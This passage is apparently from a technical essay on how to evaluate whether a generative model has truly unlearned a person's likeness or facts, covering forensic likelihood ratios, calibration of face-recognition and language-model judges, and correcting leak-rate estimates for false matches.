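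$C_{llr}$ will reveal a badly chosen population, provided that the test cases come from the right one. With the running curves, an examiner who computes ratios against random others, and meets only random others, has a $C_{llr}$ of about 0.01. If the strangers are instead women who fit Holm's description, $C_{llr}$ rises to 0.26. Switching to the correct curve lowers it to 0.08. It stays above 0.01 because these women are harder to tell from Holm than random others are.

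It is unclear what $C_{llr}$ value counts as good. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems and found that 80 of them reported $C_{llr}$. For face comparison, the values they selected as closest to casework ran from 0.12 to 1.662, and the top of that range is worse than ignoring the system. They found no clear pattern in the values and suspected that they depended more on the data set than on the method. The newer figures from Geradts are consistent with this. One recogniser scored 0.090 on high-quality synthetic scenes and 0.362 on simulated video of the same synthetic people. A low $C_{llr}$ for a company's face recogniser is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images it was tested on.

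A single number also does not show how misleading the worst ratios are. A *Tippett plot* does, using one curve for cases that show the target and another for cases that do not. Each curve gives the share of cases whose ratio is at least the value on the horizontal axis. In the six-case example, at a ratio of 1, the target curve is at two thirds and the other curve is at one third. The ratio therefore favours the wrong answer for a third of the pictures of Holm and a third of the pictures of strangers. To the right of 1, the strangers' curve shows how large their misleading ratios get.

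The plot can also show that a method separates the two groups well but gives ratios that are consistently too high or too low. Jacquet and Champod simulate one in which 96.6% of the different-person pairs receive ratios that support "same person". The two curves are far apart, but both lie almost entirely to the right of 1. Shifting every ratio downwards would correct most of the error.

### The dispute over score-based ratios

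All of this treats the score as the evidence, but the two faces contain far more information than one number. Forensic statisticians disagree about whether a likelihood ratio computed from the score alone is legitimate.

The alternative is a feature-based ratio, which uses the measurements on each object directly. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) describes it as similarity divided by typicality, meaning how well the trace fits the suspect divided by how common such a trace is among other people. A comparison score usually reflects similarity but not typicality.

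An invented example with one feature shows how feature-based and score-based ratios can differ. Face width is measured in standard deviations from the average, and a picture reproduces its subject's width with a typical error of 0.1. A disputed picture matches the target's width exactly. If the target's face is of average width, the feature-based ratio is about 10, because many other people would match too. If it is three standard deviations wider than average, the ratio is about 865. If the examiner records only the difference between the two widths, which is zero in both cases, the score-based ratio is about 14 for either face. That slightly overstates the evidence for the average face and understates it about sixtyfold for the wide one.

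Neumann and Ausdemore regard this as disqualifying. They argue that score-based ratios unpredictably overstate or understate the evidence, and that some can support two mutually exclusive propositions from the same information. In their view, scores may be useful as decision rules but should not be put into Bayes' rule. Morrison also holds that scores measuring only similarity do not give a meaningful ratio.

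Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, reply that a score contains less information, not wrong information. For somebody who knows only that the widths agree, 14 is the correct ratio. They also prove that using it pays on average. Let $\pi$ be the probabilities before the evidence, $\pi(E)$ the probabilities after it, and $c$ the expected cost of the best available decision. Then

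$$\mathbb{E}[c(\pi(E))] \le c(\pi).$$

The proof uses two facts. First, the updated probabilities, averaged over all possible evidence, equal the original ones. Second, someone who decides after seeing the evidence can choose a different action for each outcome, and so can do at least as well on average as by choosing one action for all of them. The same argument shows that the full features are at least as good as the score.

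Vergeer's paper on the classes of likelihood-ratio system reaches the same ranking in a different way and adds that the guarantee holds only for well-calibrated ratios. A badly calibrated system can leave its users worse off than if they had relied on their prior odds alone.

The mathematics favours the defenders of scores, but their guarantee holds only on average over many cases. That is useful to a forensic laboratory, which sees many suspects, but Holm is concerned only with her own face. If her face is unusual, a generic score will understate the evidence every time, however well the laboratory does overall. Vergeer accepts that a score-based system may be biased against particular people, but answers that feature-based systems also have biases, which are harder to see. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect system, but it does not help Holm.

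A better remedy for her is *anchoring*, building the curves from comparisons that involve the target's own pictures. The examiner compares photographs of Holm with one another, then her reference photograph with those of many other women. If her face is a common type, the strangers' curve moves up and the ratio falls. In the face-width example, anchoring restores the ratios of 10 and 865 exactly. With real faces it would recover only part of what the score loses, because one similarity value can't replace hundreds of measurements.

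Anchoring can change the result considerably. Jacquet and Champod cite a test on five people in which ratios from generic and anchored same-person curves fell in the same broad category of strength 59.2% of the time on average. For two of the five, it was only 28.5%. Anchoring is usually difficult because suspects supply few photographs, but a television presenter who wants the test done can supply plenty.

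Feature-based likelihood ratios are unlikely to replace score-based ones for faces soon. Vergeer's study modelled 18 chemical measurements on glass from 1,053 panels, and its best version reduced $C_{llr}$ by a factor of 4.5 on average compared with earlier feature-based systems. An existing system of another kind still did 1.5 times better than that version. The 512 numbers in an ArcFace embedding are unlikely to be easier to model than the glass measurements.

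### A face without a source

A bullet came from some gun, and a surveillance picture shows somebody who stood in front of the camera, but a generated face has no such source. Nobody posed for the picture that Holm complains about, so "it shows somebody else" may refer to a woman who does not exist. The alternative proposition therefore has to be that a model that never learned Holm would produce this picture.

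Such a reference model is already the usual gold standard for unlearning, according to *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026). The strictest form of the definition in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) limits the likelihood ratio between the edited and retrained models, so that no outcome is more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable under one as under the other, for some small $\varepsilon$.

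With the new proposition, the strangers' curve should come from the never-learned model. The examiner gives it Holm's prompt, generates many pictures and compares each with the reference photograph of Holm. Photographs of real people who fit the description are an easier substitute, but probably a poor one. Geradts generated pairs of "twins" by giving an image model the same written description with two different seeds. Although the twins shared only the description, 73–82% of the passport-style comparisons between them received a ratio above 1, in favour of "same person". Generated strangers also resembled one another far more than real strangers do. The similarity of each synthetic person to the nearest other one was 0.85–0.93, compared with 0.25–0.37 among real people. An examiner who took the strangers' curve from real photographs could therefore mistake a resemblance caused by the way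 the model generates faces for evidence that it had learned Holm's.

There is encouraging evidence, however, that a conversion from score to ratio can transfer from synthetic faces to real ones. Geradts also set the conversion using synthetic surveillance stills, adjusted the scores, and applied it to real surveillance photographs of 130 people. The $C_{llr}$ was 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 from a conversion based on the real photographs. But Geradts chose that adjustment after comparing several, and a different one gave 4–7% of the different-person pairs a ratio above 1, which is a good reason to test each transfer separately.

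Holm's own curve describes good pictures of her, but an edited model may draw a damaged version. Suppose half-erased pictures of Holm score 0.35 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ratio for a score of 0.30, against women who fit the description, is then 2.7 instead of 0.11, so the picture is again evidence that it shows Holm. An examiner who uses only the curve for good pictures will tend to mistake partial removal for complete removal.

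The new ratio also weighs the evidence that the model kept Holm's likeness, which is slightly different from her complaint. A model that never learned her likeness could still produce a picture that looks just like her by chance, and the picture would be just as embarrassing even if the ratio were low.

A search in December 2026 found no removal studies that report forensic likelihood ratios or $C_{llr}$. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve removal methods on nine measures, which cover erasure, resistance to attack, image quality and the survival of other concepts. In separate work on certification, Mansi and colleagues compute upper bounds on the leak rate, including for celebrities. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures how hard one must push the image generator before detectors recognise the erased concept, and finds that models which need a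 harder push leak less. These studies address how often or how easily a concept returns, but they do not measure the strength of the evidence in a single doubtful picture.

Neighbouring fields already use this method. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) fits a curve to a detector's scores for each of two classes and takes the logarithm of their ratio, but it does so to distinguish real speech from fake. The closest method in unlearning is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024) describes. The tester trains many models on random subsets of the data, fits two normal curves to their responses to one example, and checks which curve better explains the response of the model under test. This estimates whether the example was in the training data. In Holm's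 case, LiRA could give evidence that the company had trained on a particular photograph of her, but it would not weigh the resemblance in the disputed picture.

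## Calibrating the judge that decides whether the target is present

A likelihood ratio suits a single disputed picture, but a removal test produces hundreds or thousands of pictures, and usually the tester records only whether the judge marked each one as showing the target. Anyone who relies on the count of marked pictures needs to know the judge's *false match rate*, which is the probability that it marks a picture that does not show the target, and its *sensitivity*, which is the probability that it marks a picture that does. A count of zero is much weaker evidence of removal if the sensitivity is 40% than if it is 99%.

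### Choosing a judge and setting its threshold

The judge should not have been used in the removal. If the company edits its model until one recogniser stops finding Vera Holm, then tests it with the same recogniser, a good result shows only that the editing reached its goal. The edit may have changed the features that recogniser uses and left a face her colleagues would still recognise.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two removal methods. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on eight celebrities, scoring each by the erasure of the target minus the damage to other people. They computed the score once with CLIP and once with ArcFace. Concept Steerers came second with CLIP but last with ArcFace, where its score was negative. Unified Concept Editing came fifth with CLIP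 and second with ArcFace. The paper's own method came first with both. With CLIP as the judge, the top two methods were the two that work inside CLIP's text encoder. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if CLIP scores favored such methods. Shivam and colleagues note that CLIP scores respond to backgrounds as well as identity.

Next, the tester sets the threshold, before looking at any output of the edited model. The tester scores many pairs of held-out pictures, each pair showing two different people, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the pairs, often 1%, would pass. Neither the removal nor the later test uses these pictures.

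A false match rate of 1% is loose by the standards of face recognition. Grother, in slides on the testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives rates of missed matches at a false match rate of one in a million. A removal test can reasonably be looser, because a missed likeness is the error that would hurt Holm most, and the tester can measure the extra false matches and allow for them.

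### Measuring mistakes on generated pictures

A threshold that lets through 1% of random photographs may let through far more pictures that resemble the target. In the invented score curves from the previous section, for example, pictures of Holm averaged 0.60, half-erased pictures of her 0.35, women who fit her description 0.15 and random other people 0.05.

| Threshold | False matches among random people | False matches among women who fit the description | Sensitivity to good pictures of Holm | Sensitivity to half-erased pictures |
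|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.236 | 1% | 19% | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.383 | 0.002% | 1% | 96% | 37% |

The lower threshold wrongly identifies nearly a fifth of the lookalikes as the target. The higher one reduces that to 1% but misses almost two thirds of the half-erased pictures. No threshold avoids both problems, because the two groups' scores overlap. A company that reports only "a false match rate of 1%" could be referring to either row of the table.

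To measure these rates, the tester needs generated pictures already known to show Holm or not. The unedited model can supply good likenesses of Holm and pictures of strangers who fit her description. Damaged likenesses are harder to get, but a removal method with adjustable strength can produce them. The method of Shivam and colleagues has a strength setting that runs from 0 to 1. In their examples, the celebrity's likeness fades gradually as the setting increases, while the pose and background stay the same. People who know Holm should then label the damaged pictures, because the tester can't tell from the prompt whether a half-erased face is still hers.

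How well the original model drew the target also matters. Shivam and colleagues compared the unedited model's pictures of the same celebrity across three prompt templates and found ArcFace similarities from about 0.15 to 0.66. At 0.15 the model hardly draws the same face twice, so a low similarity after editing is weak evidence of removal. Their reference faces were also pictures from the unedited model, not photographs. Similarity to those pictures measures how far the model has moved from its old version of a person, and it could fall while the new version remained recognisable, so Holm should insist on photographs as references.

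### Error rates for different groups of people

False match rates also vary with age, sex and race. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page has a table, last updated on 5 March 2025, of how both kinds of error vary across these groups for the algorithms it tests. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images, and NIST stressed in summarising it that "different algorithms perform differently". In searches of 1.6 million American police photographs, some algorithms produced high rates of false positives for particular groups and others did not. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. The tester should therefore look up the exact recogniser in use, because a general claim that face recognition is biased, or no longer is, may be wrong about that one.

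Uneven error rates have done harm outside the laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. In a removal test, uneven error rates do less harm but still make the results misleading. If a recogniser often confuses women of Holm's age and ancestry with one another, it will mark strangers as Holm and make a successful removal look like a failure. If the tester then raises the threshold for everybody, the test will miss real likenesses of people from other groups.

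NIST's figures come from photographs of real people, and Geradts found larger differences between groups on poor pictures than on good ones. The tester should therefore repeat the check on generated faces of people like Holm, at the quality the model produces.

### Tok's audit of Arc2Face

Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, took many of these steps in an audit of Arc2Face, the face generator that Cancino Estrada and colleagues edited. Tok left its weights alone and trained a small adapter that changes the numerical description of a face before the generator receives it:

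$$A(x) = \text{normalize}(x + U(Dx)).$$

Here $x$ is the ArcFace description of a face. The matrix $D$ reduces its 512 numbers to eight, and $U$ expands those eight into a correction. The adapter is trained to turn the removed person's description into a stand-in's and to leave other people's nearly unchanged.

Tok tested whether the choice of stand-in matters, using 30 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. These were the hardest 0.5% of 5,956 candidates, people whose three nearest neighbours in ArcFace's space were unusually close. Tok chose each person's stand-in from those three neighbours under four policies: the nearest, one at random, the middle one, or the least similar. For each policy, three reference photographs and eight seeds gave 24 pictures of each removed person, or 720 in total.

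Tok set the threshold by scoring 23,856 pairs of different people and allowing a false match rate of at most 1%. That limit allowed 238 false matches (0.998%), so the score of the 238th pair, 0.1465, became the threshold for the whole study. A generated face counted as the removed person only if it passed the threshold and resembled that person more than any of the six others in a gallery. Tok did not use the gallery photographs in training, choosing stand-ins or setting the threshold.

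Arc2Face takes ArcFace descriptions as input and the adapter works on them, so ArcFace was not an independent judge. Tok therefore ran a second recogniser, AdaFace, on the same pictures, with its own threshold set at the same 1% rate.

| Stand-in | Mean similarity to the removed person | People with no match (ArcFace) | Mean share of pictures matched (ArcFace) | People with no match (AdaFace) | Mean share of pictures matched (AdaFace) |
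|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9% | 8 of 30 | 49.5% |
| Random | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8% | 20 of 30 | 22.9% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6% | 28 of 30 | 1.9% |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0% |

Under the last policy, 710 of the 720 attempts produced a detectable face, so broken pictures do not explain the improvement. In all 710, the closest person in the gallery was the stand-in. The model drew the people it was meant to keep equally well under every policy, with about 89% of their pictures matching.

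AdaFace's match rates for each person and policy correlated with ArcFace's at 0.94 and differed by 4.6 percentage points on average. Tok reasonably concludes that the trend is not just an artifact of ArcFace. But both judges used the same software to find and align faces, so neither could recognize a face that the software missed. The stand-ins were also chosen using ArcFace similarities, and adding a second judge does not change that choice.

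The similarity of 0.87 in the first row is suspiciously high for two different people. Geradts found that real people's nearest neighbours scored only 0.25–0.37. Averaging several photographs, as Tok did, raises such scores, but probably not that far. Some of the nearest "neighbours" may be the same celebrity filed under two identity numbers, which Tok does not discuss. Under the nearest policy, the judge assigned about 52% of the faces to the removed person and 48% to the stand-in, close to what one would expect if it were choosing between two labels for one face. If these are duplicates, the recognisers were correct to keep identifying the removed person, and the 51.9% reveals little about lookalikes. Duplicates would not explain the difference between the middle and least similar stand-ins, but that difference is much smaller.

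Tok lists other limits. Anyone who controls the generator can leave out the adapter, so it does not erase the identity from the weights. The 30 people were chosen to provoke failures, so the rates do not describe typical removals. The study did not check whether expression, pose or other attributes were preserved.

The most important limit is that the stand-ins are real people, so every success in the last row is a picture of someone who may not have agreed to it. If the company redirected "Vera Holm" to another presenter, its test would show that Holm was gone, but the model would now produce pictures of the other woman instead. Tok recommends using synthetic faces or people who have consented. A tester can catch the transfer by searching the outputs for the stand-in as well as for Holm.

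### When the judge creates the success

Many tests count an image with no face as a successful removal, because it cannot match anybody. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model. Each time, they generated 250 pictures of the removed people and recorded how many contained a detectable face. With the removal method Erased Stable Diffusion, the share was 66–74%, so at least a quarter of the pictures counted as successes without any test of identity. With AdvUnlearn, it was 71% after removing one celebrity. With Unified Concept Editing, it stayed above 98%, so that method's low recognition scores reflect changed faces.

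Shivam and colleagues found the same imbalance in their own method. The detector found no face in 20.8% of the pictures of removed people, compared with 3.4% for similar people the model was meant to keep. They compared only the faces it found, so the missing ones didn't lower the average, but this left only 38 pictures of removed people.

Both ways of handling the missing faces are valid, but they measure different things. Suppose that 90 of Holm's 300 pictures have no face and the recogniser marks 21 of the rest. That is 7% of all pictures, which is relevant to how often a request produces her, and 10% of the pictures with faces, which is more relevant to whether the model still draws her when it draws anybody. A report should give both percentages, along with the number of missing faces before and after the edit. Somebody should also look at the faceless pictures, because the detector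 may have missed faces in them. Tok lowered the detector setting from the usual 0.5 to 0.1 because, in preliminary tests, 0.5 missed so many faces that the results mostly reflected the detector.

Counting only the top match can mislead in a similar way. Under Tok's least similar policy, the pictures had a median similarity of 0.23 to the removed person, well above the threshold of 0.1465, so more than half would have counted as matches on the threshold alone. They were not counted because the stand-in was also in the gallery and scored higher. This does not prove that the removed person was still visible, because the stand-ins themselves averaged 0.29 against the people they replaced, and a perfect picture of a stand-in might well have passed too. Tok had set the threshold on ordinary pairs of people, and it was too loose for pairs selected for their resemblance. The 0% therefore means only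 that the faces looked more like somebody else, and they may still have resembled the target.

Averages can hide failures for particular people. The middle policy's mean was 2.6%, but 28 of the 30 people had no matches, so the other two must have averaged about 40%. The removal failed for those two, and the low mean doesn't show that Holm wouldn't be one of them. Tok also reports how often at least one of eight seeds produced a match, which is closer to what a persistent user would see. That figure was 6.7% for the middle policy and 67% for the nearest. Testers should publish each person's result and the highest-scoring pictures so that readers can check the worst cases.

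### Human panels and language-model judges

Human judgement is the natural check on a recogniser, since most complaints about a likeness begin when somebody recognises it. In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) asked 54 participants to compare 12 pairs of portraits, each with one made before unlearning and one after, and decide whether both showed the same person. They also used the recogniser CurricularFace to measure how similar each new portrait was to the person's photograph.

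| Method and number of people removed | Mean similarity to the photograph | Participants' "same person" rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIA, one person | 0.05 | 28% |
| IREU, one person | 0.01 | 7% |
| BIA, five people | 0.15 | 59% |
| IREU, five people | 0.02 | 12.5% |

Participants still saw the same person more than a quarter of the time, even though a mean similarity of 0.05 suggests near-complete removal. Part of the gap arises because the two measurements compared different things. Participants saw two generated portraits, and when CurricularFace compared new portraits with old ones in the same way, BIA's similarities were 0.30 and 0.43. Participants may also have judged that two portraits matched because of hair, clothing and background.

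Human judges need calibration as much as software does. Shi and colleagues report no control pairs with known answers, so it is hard to tell whether the 7% reflects surviving likenesses or the panel's ordinary false match rate. More participants would not fix this or make the 12 pairs more representative of the model's output. A better panel for Holm would include people who know her well. They would see pictures in random order, without the prompts, including unedited pictures of Holm and pictures of other women who fit her description. Their answers to those two groups would give the panel's sensitivity and false match rate.

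A language model that accepts images can judge far more pictures than a human panel can. The best evidence on this kind of judge comes from removing nudity, not faces. Farashah and colleagues tested their method on the image model FLUX.1-dev using several collections of attack prompts. On one collection, NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, still marked 48% of the edited model's pictures. When they looked at marked pictures from the attack tests, they found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. They then used LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, and it marked 16% of the pictures from the same collection. On another collection, NudeNet marked 68% of the *unedited* model's pictures and LlavaGuard marked 12%.

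Disagreements that large make either number hard to use alone. NudeNet made false matches on clothed people, but we don't know how many naked people LlavaGuard misses, since Farashah and colleagues give no sensitivity for it on these pictures. They also brought in the second judge after an awkward result from the first. It would be fairer to name both judges in advance and have people label a random sample of the pictures, including some that neither judge marked.

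A language model asked whether a picture shows Holm may refuse to identify a real person, and a carelessly written script could count the refusal as a no. The model may also base its answer on the television studio and ignore the face. Giving it a reference photograph, cropping the backgrounds and withholding the prompt used to generate the picture would help, but the tester would still need to measure its errors on pictures already known to show Holm or someone else.

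### Judging text

For a language model, the judge must decide whether an answer reveals the removed information. The simplest judges, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Vera Holm was born in Aarhus" (an invented fact). The answer "Vera Holm was born in Lisbon" repeats five of the six words but gets the birthplace wrong, while "She comes from Aarhus" repeats only one word and reveals the birthplace.

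Searching the output for a name, or deleting it, is even cruder. A search for "Vera Holm" will mark a polite refusal to discuss her but miss a paragraph that identifies her only as the presenter of her programme. Deleting her name would not change that paragraph. Models also connect people with descriptions. In the text encoder that Shivam and colleagues studied, "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did.

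*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 measures on language models whose knowledge was controlled. The information to detect was 400 examples from TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The researchers trained 30 models on this information in different forms, such as biographies and paraphrased answers, and another 30 on similar material without it. A measure's *faithfulness* is how often it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

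For each measure, they also tested *robustness* on unlearned models that had already passed it. One test compressed the models to lower-precision numbers and penalised the measure if its score jumped, since compression adds no information. The other trained the unlearned models on the removed facts, along with a reference model that had never seen them. If the reference model's score rose by 0.2 and an unlearned model's by 0.4, the measure got a robustness score of 0.5, because the unlearned model had recovered the facts twice as fast as the reference model learned them.

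*Extraction Strength* did best overall. It measures how much of the correct answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. *Exact Memorization*, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct ones before them, came second. *Truth Ratio*, which compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one, was the most faithful but much less robust.

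*Open-MMUnlearning* repeated the exercise in October 2026 with 13 measures on models that take both images and text as input. The table gives a selection from the two studies.

| Measure | Faithfulness, text models | Robustness, text models | Faithfulness, image-and-text models | Robustness, image-and-text models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |
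| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.72 | not tested | not tested |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| BLEU | not tested | not tested | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| KS test | not tested | not tested | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Min-K% uses the probabilities of a text's least likely words to predict whether the text was in the training data. The KS test compares the distribution of an unlearned model's Truth Ratios with that of a reference model. It almost perfectly distinguished models that had the knowledge from those that didn't, but it requires a suitable reference model.

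BLEU had the best combined score in the newer study and ROUGE came second, although ROUGE had been one of the less faithful measures for text models. *Open-MMUnlearning* cautions that the success of word overlap may depend on how closely the models' answers follow the reference wording. Judging with BLEU is easy when a model has learned to answer in the reference's phrases, but it would be harder if a user asked for a summary or a translation. The rankings therefore seem to depend on the models and questions, so a tester should repeat the comparison on material similar to the case being tested.

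A faithful measure may still judge a single answer poorly. Dorna and colleagues compared whole models over 400 examples, where many small differences could add up to a clear separation. A test of whether a model still retains Holm's home address depends on a single fact, so the tester needs the judge's false match rate and sensitivity on individual answers, measured on paraphrases and partial disclosures that people have labelled.

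## Correcting the flag rate for false matches and base rates

Suppose the company tests its edited model on prompts that describe Vera Holm without naming her. The recogniser, with its threshold at 0.236, marks 205 of 1,000 images as Holm, a flag rate of 20.5%. The leak rate could be far lower, because at that threshold the recogniser also marks many strangers who fit her description. The flag rate alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the removal failed.

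### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let $\ell$ be the leak rate, $f$ the flag rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $m$ its false match rate. Every marked picture is either a likeness that the judge caught or a stranger that it mistook for the target, so

$$f = s\,\ell + m\,(1-\ell) = m + (s-m)\,\ell.$$

With no leaks at all, the flag rate would be $m$. Replacing a stranger with the target raises the chance of a flag from $m$ to $s$, so each percentage point of leakage adds $s-m$ points. Solving for the leak rate gives

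$$\ell = \frac{f-m}{s-m}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in the same way and note that it fails when $s = m$, because the judge then flags the target only as often as it flags anyone else, and its flags carry no information.

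In Holm's case, the sensitivity is 99.9%. For the false match rate, we could use 1%, the rate for random people, or 19.46%, the rate for women who fit her description. Both rates come from the invented score curves.

| False match rate | Estimated leak rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (random people) | 19.7% | 17.2% to 22.2% |
| 19.46% (women who fit the description) | 1.3% | −1.8% to 4.4% |

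Depending on the false-match rate, the same 205 flags could mean that one picture in five shows Holm or that perhaps none do. The second row applies here because the prompts asked for a woman like Holm. The exact sensitivity matters much less. If the leaked pictures are half-erased likenesses, which the recogniser catches 87% of the time, the estimate rises only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

### An interval that goes below zero

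The intervals come from the standard error

$$\frac{1}{s-m}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images. In the second row it is 1.6 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way.

If the model never drew Holm, pictures of strangers would still produce about 195 flags per 1,000 images, and chance would often move the count by 10 or 20 either way. Any count below 195 gives a negative estimate of the leak rate, even though the true rate can't be negative. Because the lower limit of −1.8% is below zero, the 205 flags are compatible with no leak. They are also compatible with a leak rate of 4.4%, or 44 pictures of Holm in every 1,000.

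A report can cut the interval off at zero, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does. But an average over several tests should use the uncut estimates. Raising the negative ones to zero would reduce the downward chance errors but not the upward ones, which would tend to make the average too high.

With 150 flags, the estimate would be −5.5% and the interval −8.3% to −2.8%. Edwards and colleagues attribute intervals wholly below zero to a mismatch between the observed rate and the assumed error rates. This can happen in a removal test because some edits push the model's pictures away from the target, so the strangers it generates may look less like Holm than ordinary women of her description do. If so, the assumed false match rate is too high, and subtracting it could hide real leaks.

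So far the error rates have been treated as known, but the tester has to estimate them from labelled pictures. If $m_1$ labelled pictures show the target and $m_0$ do not, the variance of the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{(s-m)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \ell^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\ell)^2\,\frac{m(1-m)}{m_0}\right].$$

When leaks are rare, the last term matters far more than the middle one. If the 19.46% false match rate came from 500 pictures of strangers, Holm's interval would widen to between −4.0% and 6.6%. Generating a million more images from the edited model would narrow it only to between −3.0% and 5.6%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the false match rate.

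In an East African study described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered this estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

The choice of interval also matters. Most of the methods in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* treat the error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval accounts for uncertainty in those rates, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate count, and about two of each to the main count. In their simulations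 with 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled cases, this interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

### Measuring the background rate

The *background rate* is the flag rate of a model that never learned the target, given the same prompts, so it is the natural estimate of how often strangers would trigger a flag. An error in this rate changes the estimated leak rate by a similar amount. If Holm's background rate were 15% instead of 19.46%, the estimated leak rate would be 6.5% instead of 1.3%.

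Published removal tests tend to omit this correction. Farashah and colleagues define the risk of a leak with an indicator that equals 1 exactly when a picture shows the concept, and they assume the risk on harmless prompts is about zero. That is reasonable for a perfect detector, but their experiments use NudeNet, which flags some clothed people. Shi and colleagues report several celebrity scores of 0.67% and 1.33%, which are one and two pictures out of 150. A false match rate of 1% would produce one or two flags in 150 pictures even if nothing leaked.

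The background rate is specific to a set of prompts. Suppose only half of Holm's 1,000 images came from descriptions, and the other half came from her name alone. Given only her name, a model that never learned her generates random faces. The average background rate would then be 10.2%, and 205 flags would imply a leak rate of 11.5%. Correcting each half separately would be better because the judge's error rates differ between them.

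The most direct way to measure the background rate is to run the prompts through a reference model. But training one costs money, and it only shows how strangers look without an edit. If the company redirected Holm to a stand-in who resembles her, the edited model's strangers will cause more false matches than the reference model's.

Using an invented name takes less work. The tester replaces "Vera Holm" with a made-up name, runs the edited model again, and still compares the pictures with Holm's photograph. This keeps the edited model's drawing style, but a name also suggests an age and a nationality, so a badly chosen one will produce people of the wrong age or nationality. A more serious problem arises if the prompts also mention Holm's programme. Any leak through the programme will appear under both names, and the correction will subtract it as background.

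Matched descriptions have a similar weakness. The tester asks for women of Holm's age and appearance in a television studio, leaving out anything specific to her. If the description is too loose, the strangers look too little like Holm and the correction counts some false matches as leaks, but a description that is too close may make the model generate Holm herself, which hides the leak. Another company's model avoids this second problem only if it never learned Holm, and its faces may differ in other ways. Photographs of real women can't contain leaks, but generated strangers resemble one another more than real ones do, so photographs will probably give too low a false-match rate.

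Because these errors go in different directions, a tester without a reference model should use at least two substitutes and report the leak rate under each. If the leak rate is 1% under one and 6% under the other, the background rate is the main source of uncertainty, and a narrow interval around either figure would be misleading.

### Recent work on automated judges

Most recent work on this correction concerns language models that grade other models' answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to identify pairs of comments in which different reviewers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the other 94 as similar.

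The study then applied the correction to a much larger set and computed intervals by resampling. Each of 10,000 rounds drew a new sample of papers and new error rates consistent with the labelled pairs, then recomputed the answer. The interval was the middle 95% of the answers. This procedure assumes that the judge's error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs. It would also suit Holm's test if each round resampled prompts instead of papers, because pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other.

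That assumption can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the language model Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false match rate was 0.382 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.094 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false conclusion, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

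A recogniser's error rates may differ between the unedited model and the edited one, so a tester who measures them on the first and applies them to the second risks a misleading correction. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that attack success rates can make two systems appear to differ in safety when only the judge's accuracy on their outputs differs. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when those rates are high or unstable.

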